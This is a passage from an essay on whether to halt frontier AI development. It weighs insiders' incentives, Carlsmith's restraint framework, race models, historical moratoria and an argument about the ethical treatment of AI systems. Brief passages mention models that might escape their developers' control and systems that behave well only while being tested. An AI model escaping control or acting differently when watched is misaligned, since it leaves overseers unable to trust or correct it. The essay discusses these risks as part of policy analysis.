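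By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), for which more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety or felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Anthropic replied that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

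The report disproves the strong version of the incentive objection, that nobody with a career in AI can support a halt. It can't show how common that support is, because the two companies employ thousands of people, and those who talk to a journalist about their fears are probably more frightened than the rest.

These cases also suggest that people select themselves into AI companies by whether they think the race can be stopped, rather than by optimism about the danger. The companies have clearly hired many people who aren't optimistic. But someone who thinks AI may kill everyone and that governments could halt its development has little reason to join. Someone equally frightened who thinks the race is unstoppable can join in good conscience, hoping to make the winner more careful. The companies would then fill up with people who believe the race objection, without the job having changed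 anyone's mind.

Motivated reasoning could have its greatest effect on the belief that a halt isn't feasible. According to The Next Web, Coxon thinks researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead. An employee who admits that AI is dangerous can still feel comfortable about the job as long as a halt seems impossible. Outsiders should therefore be more suspicious when insiders say that a halt isn't feasible than when they say that AI is dangerous.

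### What a motive does to an argument and to testimony

Showing that someone has a career interest in opposing a halt doesn't refute their argument if other people can check it. Nora Belrose's claim about overhang, for example, depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve, not on who makes the claim. Arguments against a halt also persuade some people who don't build AI for a living. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes a unilateral stop, and the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya thinks a voluntary freeze has virtually no chance.

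Motives matter more when people have to rely on someone's judgement. Only employees have seen the strongest unreleased models, so outsiders can't easily check an employee's claim that the risks are manageable.

Suppose someone begins with even odds on whether a halt is right, and experts would reject a halt 90 percent of the time if it were wrong but only 20 percent of the time if it were right. An expert's rejection then makes the odds 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1, against the halt. If incentives would lead experts to reject a halt 60 percent of the time even if it were right, the odds become 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. The chance that a halt is wrong falls from 82 percent to 60 percent, so the rejection is still evidence against a halt, but much weaker evidence.

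An expert who supports a halt provides stronger evidence than one who rejects it. One expert's support makes the odds 8 to 1 in favour of a halt (0.8/0.1) without career incentives, and 4 to 1 (0.4/0.1) with them. If the incentives also discouraged half the experts who would otherwise have supported a halt by mistake, the odds would return to 8 to 1 (0.4/0.05).

With several experts, the assumption about incentives can reverse the conclusion:

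| What the experts say | Odds without incentives | Odds with incentives |
|---|---|---|
| One rejects a halt | 4.5 to 1 against | 1.5 to 1 against |
| One supports a halt | 8 to 1 in favour | 4 to 1 in favour |
| Seven reject it and three support it | 73 to 1 against | 3.7 to 1 in favour |

The surprising result in the last row follows from how many rejections to expect. Without the incentives, about two in ten experts would reject a halt if it were right and nine in ten if it were wrong, so seven rejections suggest that it is wrong. With the incentives, six in ten would reject it even if it were right. Seven is closer to six than to nine, so the same seven rejections now suggest that the halt is right.

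That row treats the ten opinions as independent. Experts who work together and read the same essays influence one another, so the real odds would be closer to even in both columns. The 60 percent figure is also invented, and the result depends on it. Someone who thinks incentives raise the 20 percent only to 25 should still give experts' rejections considerable weight.

Incentives can also distort a debate even when every argument in it is sound. If well-paid, talented people spend their time looking for objections to a halt and few people look for replies, the objections will seem stronger than they are. A reader can correct for this by looking for the best reply to each objection, which is more useful than guessing at the objector's motives.

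### The incentives of people who want a halt

Campaigners for a halt also have career incentives. MIRI raises money and has published a book on the strength of its warnings, and an employee there who decided that alignment was easy would probably lose a job and many friends. Politicians gain attention from the subject, as do people who resign in public. Fortune (2026), for example, counted more than 150 million views of Coxon's post within two days. Ngo thought that parts of the AI safety community already rewarded people for sounding pessimistic, just as circles that want faster AI development rewarded optimism.

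A campaign could also attract people whose main concern isn't safety. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation that left a supporter of a pause warier of the idea. One objection was that "rent-seekers" and people threatened by economic disruption would join the cause, while skilled lobbyists bent the rules towards whatever paid best. This is a reason to expect a badly written law, but less clearly a reason to distrust the campaigners. Someone who wants to stop AI to keep a job has a real interest at stake and may also be right about the danger.

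The financial incentives are far from equal, since few campaigners could expect to make $10 million from a halt. Reputation and friendship probably affect the two sides more equally. It counts in MIRI's favour that it admitted its own alignment research had failed, which could have driven donors away.

### How to test the objection

Polls show that most Americans want companies to wait until superintelligence is safe, while people in AI are much more likely to dismiss the idea. The incentive objection predicts this difference, but so does the theory that people in AI know more about what a halt would involve. Better studies could distinguish between these explanations.

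Researchers could survey the same machine learning students before they take jobs, a few years later, and again after some have left, asking each time what they think of a halt. If those who joined AI companies already opposed a halt as students, self-selection would be the better explanation. If their views shifted after they joined and shifted back after they left, that would suggest the job had influenced them, though people often change their minds before choosing to leave.

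Anthropic's share sale offers a way to test whether money in particular affects employees' views on a halt. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35 percent after the company announces its 2026 earnings. Anonymous surveys before and after the announcement could show whether employees who sold became more favourable to a halt. Those who sell may differ from those who don't, so a better test would compare employees in similar jobs who joined just before and just after a jump in the company's valuation. They would have similar knowledge but very different amounts of money at stake.

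A list experiment could test whether employees hide their views. Half of the employees, chosen at random, would see four unrelated statements and report only how many they agreed with. The other half would do the same with a fifth statement added, "My company should stop training more capable models". If the second group agreed with 0.3 more statements on average, about 30 percent of employees would hold that view, and nobody would have had to admit it. A much lower figure in an ordinary signed survey would mean that many were keeping quiet. If the two figures matched, employees would be saying what they think, though motivated reasoning could still have shaped their views.

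## How the choice is framed

A survey of AI employees would be only as informative as the options it offered. American voters, for example, preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban. Experts' arguments about a halt also depend on which options they consider, and experts often leave some out.

Suppose someone values a future with an aligned superintelligence at 100, a future with no superintelligence at 50, and a catastrophe at 0, and thinks that building one now has a 70 percent chance of going well. If the only choices are to build it now or never, they should build it, because its expected value is 70, which is more than 50. If they can also wait, and waiting would raise the chance of success to 90 percent, they should wait. If someone then persuades them that waiting is impossible, they should go back to building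 it now, even though their values and their view of the danger haven't changed.

### Four framings

A government can restrict AI training and pay for alignment research at the same time, but some people treat halting AI and aligning it as alternatives. Tam Hunt would give up alignment work in favor of a halt because he thinks safety research encourages companies to keep developing AI. Nora Belrose opposed a pause because she thought it would deprive alignment researchers of models to study. The two approaches do compete for donors' money and people's careers.

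Most proposals treat a halt as a means to alignment. MIRI wants its treaty to last until researchers know how to align a superintelligence, so a halt without progress on alignment would only postpone the danger. Yampolskiy thinks the only safe course is never to build a superintelligence, so he would be content with a halt without that progress if it were permanent.

Others believe that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. On this view, halting is not an option, and the only useful work is making AI safe.

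Amodei thinks people's choices determine the risk, so he writes in his November essay that the question is "not just whether to build AI, but also how". This is a useful correction to arguments from a single probability of doom. But speed and timing are part of how people build something, so "stop for two years, then continue" also answers his question. He says the "how" matters so much because a sizable number of companies and countries can build powerful AI, which is close to saying that somebody will. His framing suits a company better than a legislature, because a company that decides not to build AI can't stop its rivals, while a legislature can decide for every company in the country.

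### Carlsmith's three factors

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but says he speaks only for himself, has made the most careful attempt to fit halting and alignment into one plan. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes three factors that help people develop advanced AI safely:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
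- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a particular step would be.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer AI development, or hold it back, when safety requires it.

Alignment research is a large part of safety progress, and a halt is an extreme form of restraint. Safety progress, restraint and risk evaluation are each more useful when the others are strong. Suppose evaluators find that a company's next model would probably escape the company's control. The finding is of little use if nobody can stop the company from training the model. If a regulator can stop it, researchers have time to find a safer method, and the evaluators can check whether it works. Without the research, the regulator could only ban the model indefinitely or let it go ahead, and it would need the evaluators to know when to do either.

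Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often avoid its basic logic. If they accept that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down, then their position in those cases amounts to "our plan is to die". He also disagrees with people who would work only on a ban. He cites a 2024 blog post that says Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment until it had made itself more intelligent, though he notes that Yudkowsky has supported some interpretability research. Dropping alignment research would make more sense if only a ban lasting several decades could save humanity, but Carlsmith sees no reason to be confident of that. He thinks the research could make a difference with or without a halt.

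Carlsmith prefers a halt that works more like a responsible scaling policy, with a new decision at each level of capability. People tend to picture a single pause instead, after which the race resumes. Whoever ran Carlsmith's version would need to stop dangerous work ("red-lighting"), let safety research continue, and approve the next step once it was safe enough ("green-lighting").

Approving new models is the hard part of a treaty between rival countries. Within one country, companies could show their methods to a regulator that kept them secret, and go on competing. The United States and China have no comparable neutral body. If American developers had to convince international inspectors that their next model was safe, they might have to reveal how it worked, and American officials would assume that China would soon find out. A secret Chinese project could then use those methods, which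 would shorten the time the halt could safely last. A treaty that only stops development avoids this problem until someone wants to resume it.

### When restraint helps and when it harms

Carlsmith first imagines a world in which governments could start and stop a halt rationally and everyone complied. He thinks people in that world would delay superintelligence for at least a few years. By his reasoning, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much future generations count. He expects the first years of a halt to meet that threshold comfortably, because researchers would begin with the easiest problems. His reasoning and threshold are similar to those in the simpler version of Bostrom's calculation.

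For the same reason, he warns against demanding formal proof or an overwhelming consensus before restarting development. Once another year of waiting adds more danger than research removes, a longer halt makes people less safe, even if some risk of misalignment remains. This is a problem for the Statement on Superintelligence, which sets a high standard for lifting its prohibition and doesn't mention the dangers of waiting.

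Better algorithms limit how long a real halt could last. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need 3.3 halvings to catch up with the halted leaders, which would take a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Research would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would be doing it with fewer chips, though AI could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition controlling most chips could be reasonably confident of a halt lasting at least a few years, but doubts that it could manage decades. This makes a pause of a few years look more feasible than the longer halt MIRI wants.

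He worries most about concentration of power. Since no neutral body could approve AI development between rivals, governments might merge it into one international project, or one country might enforce the rules through military dominance. Either would put very powerful AI in few hands. Ensuring nobody was secretly improving algorithms would also take surveillance that he finds much more frightening than monitoring chips.

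A halt could also erase democratic countries' lead over authoritarian ones. Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Some assume permanent dictatorship could never be nearly as bad as extinction, and others doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence anyway. He also lists smaller dangers, including overhang and a political backlash against a badly run halt.

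Carlsmith and Amodei have much the same worries about a pause, and a suspicious reader could attribute that to their shared employer, Anthropic. But Carlsmith's conclusion is less convenient for the company. He thinks many kinds of restraint deserve serious effort, including ambitious agreements between rival countries, whereas Amodei calls a pause undesirable. Carlsmith still thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that no restraint would be good enough to prevent it forever.

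### Whether AI is inevitable

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are better understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technology than as disagreements about material facts. The founders of Mechanize, who also criticised MIRI's book, take an extreme position in these debates. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. It argues that people can put barriers in the stream's way but will still develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order".

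Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, objects to this determinism in *Technocalvinism*. He argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others, and complains that Mechanize's advice is to join what you can't beat. Mechanize's determinism is also convenient for it, because it wants to automate the whole economy.

Even if Mechanize is right, its argument is a strong objection only to a permanent ban. Mechanize accepts that barriers can delay a technology, and most supporters of a halt want a delay. If barriers delayed superintelligence by ten years, alignment researchers would have that much longer to work on the problem.

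Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, noticed this mistake before the 2023 letter. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she suspects that people who realise they can't stall AI forever treat any delay as worthless. She also complains of a double standard. In her caricature, people worried about extinction spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, then give up. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that coordinating so many people is unrealistic. Grace only tentatively favours slowing AI down, but she thinks people were dismissing the idea without examining it.

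Grace's evidence against inevitability is that people often hold back valuable technologies, including nuclear power, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. This example shows that people can hold back a technology even when doing so causes harm, but it is weak evidence that they should. Grace adds that economic forces can be weak even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

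Coordination does not always need a treaty. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it would do them no good. If leaders came to see building superintelligence the same way, good information might achieve much of what a treaty would. But some leaders would still misjudge the danger, and a single mistake could be catastrophic.

Grace also built simple models of an AI race, in which going faster is often the wrong choice. In one case, an unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a player's rival puts all its effort into capabilities. If the player puts everything into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to zero, but half of its safety work also protects the rival's AI. In this model, that protection is worth more than the lost chance of winning, so the player does better by not racing. The result depends on the rival using the player's safety research,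 and Grace calls her models flawed.

Carlsmith, who draws on her work, shows how expecting a race can cause one. Suppose a country puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If it expects the rival to rush, it has a strong reason to rush too. If it expects the rival to go slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. Going slowly is then better as long as the country values a world run by the rival at more than a ninth of one it runs itself, counting extinction as zero and the world after a joint slowdown as halfway between the two. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because each hunter will help to catch the stag only if the others do. A government that announces that a race is unavoidable gives its rival a reason to race. As in the model by Roussel and colleagues, one unworried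 government is enough to prevent a joint slowdown.

Nate Sharpe reached similar conclusions in 2025 after a 12-week course on AI safety. His *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* borrows a proposal that developers avoid combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system. A program that predicts protein structures has only high intelligence, while a self-driving car also has autonomy. Sharpe considered the language models of the time intelligent and general but not autonomous. Developers have since turned such models into agents that can work for hours, so the proposal would now restrict products already in use.

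Despite his title, Sharpe doesn't support an immediate pause. He thinks it isn't feasible or quite warranted yet, and fears that a pause that achieved little would make people ignore later calls for one. He would rather build agreement now on the warning signs that should trigger a global pause. The attack on Hugging Face would have been a plausible trigger, but governments had made no such agreement.

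### Three precedents

The case that most resembles a conditional pause is the moratorium on recombinant DNA. By the early 1970s, biologists could combine genes from different species, and nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking scientists to stop two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-replicating DNA, and the other joined self-replicating DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. As *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* recounts, the moratorium was voluntary and was to last until an international conference had assessed the risks. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. It lifted part of the ban and recommended containment that matched the estimated risk of each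 experiment.

Some scientists had objections like those Bostrom now raises about delaying AI. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that at an earlier Asilomar meeting, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would slow cancer research and argued that scientists who believed in controlling cancer should accept some risk.

Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries then banned the cloning of people. Nobody is known to have cloned a human baby since, though no binding worldwide treaty forbids it. Sharpe credits near-universal revulsion, and adds that humans develop so slowly that anyone who tried would wait years to see the results. Grace points to a related case, in which a scientist in China went to prison for editing babies' genes. She thinks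 countries have barely pursued such technology, even though it could make them more competitive and no explicit agreement forbids it.

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised the conference, while states organised the treaty. Compliance with the treaty could not be effectively verified, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. Sharpe notes that giving up these weapons was relatively easy because they offered no direct profit and other weapons were more effective.

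| | Recombinant DNA | Human reproductive cloning | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people held back | Two types of experiment | The birth of cloned people | Development and stockpiling | Nothing yet, beyond brief delays by single companies |
| For how long | About seven months | Nearly 30 years so far | Over 50 years, with secret violations | – |
| Profit at stake | Little at the time | Little | Almost none | Potentially trillions of dollars |
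| Military value | Possible but unproven | Very little | Some, but less than other weapons | High |
| Ease of detection | Fairly easy, with few laboratories | Hard until someone reveals a birth | Hard, because the same laboratories can do medical research | Easy for large training runs, hard for algorithms |

People had much less to gain from any of these technologies than they have from AI. Nobody ever had a stake in cloning comparable to the value of Anthropic alone. The difference in detection is less clear-cut, because inspectors could find a giant data centre more easily than a germ-warfare laboratory, but a secret group working on algorithms could be as hard to find as the Soviet programme was. Sharpe admits most of these differences and adds that many of the successful agreements date from about 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually favourable time.

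The precedents are good evidence that researchers can agree to a short pause and that countries can give up something few people badly want, but weak evidence that countries could go without the world's most valuable technology for decades. Still, AI's profits and military value depend on the system obeying its owner.

Governments may also lose the option of halting AI development. *The Closing Window* (2026) analyses which world events and changes in AI development could make it harder for governments to restrain AI. Cheaper training is an obvious candidate. If a government did nothing in 2026 because it wrongly believed AI was inevitable, AI might actually be inevitable a few years later.

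### A moratorium for two problems

All four framings assume that aligning an AI system would be good. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that it could also be a serious wrong, because some future systems may have interests. They think a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests.

Their main example is Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain in an imagined 2080. Her makers trick her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she will do. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory and adjust her mind. They delete many copies of her and sell others as unpaid labour. Bradley and Saad count ten possible wrongs in this treatment: creating her for use, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying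 her any political voice.

Many of these follow from ordinary safety methods. A system that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over, so testers have reason to deceive it, and they would still need to even if they did it more kindly.

Emma's makers might argue that the pleasure they give her makes up for the harm. Bradley and Saad reply that doing a colleague favours doesn't entitle anyone to punch them, and that making later copies happy does nothing for the deleted ones. Her makers might also argue that a less ethical company would otherwise build such a system first. But if every company acted on that excuse, together they would create the race that each used as its justification.

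The argument is less certain for the successors of today's language models, which are much less like people. In a 2020 survey that Bradley and Saad cite, about 50 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards accepting that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22 percent rejected or leaned towards rejecting it. Bradley and Saad don't claim to know whether Emma has interests like a person's, but they argue that even a 1 percent chance would be enough to require a justification, given how many copies her makers run and for how long.

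One proposed remedy is a worldwide moratorium on deep-learning systems and brain emulations more advanced than today's frontier models, until there is an adequate plan for both aligning them and treating them ethically. Companies could continue to develop narrow tools. A halt that ended once researchers solved alignment might end too early to ensure ethical treatment, because their methods might wrong the systems.

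The same concern applies to research during a halt. Carlsmith hopes that large numbers of AI systems will do alignment research then. He also discusses brain emulation as a way to get trustworthy researchers who work at a computer's speed, although he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. If any of these systems had interests, the research could involve the treatment that Bradley and Saad object to.

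Their story also contains a warning about how to word a ban. After a series of disasters in the 2030s, governments forbid models more advanced than a fictional GPT-7. Emma's makers comply because brain emulation doesn't count as such a model under the official benchmarks.

Bradley and Saad admit that a moratorium may be unrealistic and that the opportunity for one may soon pass. They tentatively suggest four other policies. Governments could ban particular designs, such as those that combine signs of consciousness with dangerous capabilities. Governments could also fund research on AI safety and consciousness, tax the creation or mistreatment of systems that show signs of having interests, or give such systems legal protection. Legal protection, like Maria Sekatskaya's social contract, could conflict with safety because officials would find it harder to switch off a dangerous system that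 had a right to exist.

### The cases compared

The last column of the table shows which claim critics mainly attack. "Risk" means they doubt that the measure would reduce the danger much, "cost" means they dispute how its benefits compare with its drawbacks, and "feasibility" means they doubt that anyone could achieve it.

| Case | What stops | Until when | Who must agree | What critics attack |
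|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Joy's relinquishment | Research on the most dangerous technologies | No end date | Governments, companies and scientists worldwide | Feasibility |
| Roman Yampolskiy's ban | Building superintelligence | Never lifted | Every country able to build it | Cost, feasibility |
| The 2023 open letter | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All key developers, or their governments | Risk, cost, feasibility |
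| Anthropic's 2023 promise | Its own training of more powerful models | Its safeguards are adequate | Anthropic | Risk |
| MIRI's treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Scientists know how to align a superintelligence | The United States and China, then others | Cost, feasibility |
| The Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | Feasibility |
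| The Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI for a time, superintelligence for good | A new agency has set rules (pause only) | Congress and the president | Cost, feasibility |
| Nick Bostrom's final pause | Wide release of a finished general AI | Usually months or a few years | Whoever controls the system | Cost (some think he overrates the cost of waiting) |
| Amodei's speed limit | Using a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | Congress and the president | Risk (too short a delay) |
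| The AI Futures Project's pause | American AI research and development | A deal with China, or the failure of talks | The US government, then China | Cost, feasibility |
| Geoffrey Irving's lone pause | One company's work on more capable models | It resumes if no one follows | One company | Risk |
| Carlsmith's restraint | Any step not yet shown to be safe enough | Evaluators approve that step | Companies and governments, including rival ones | Cost, feasibility |
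| Bradley and Saad's moratorium | AI and brain emulations beyond today's frontier | There is a plan for alignment and ethical treatment | Governments worldwide | Feasibility |
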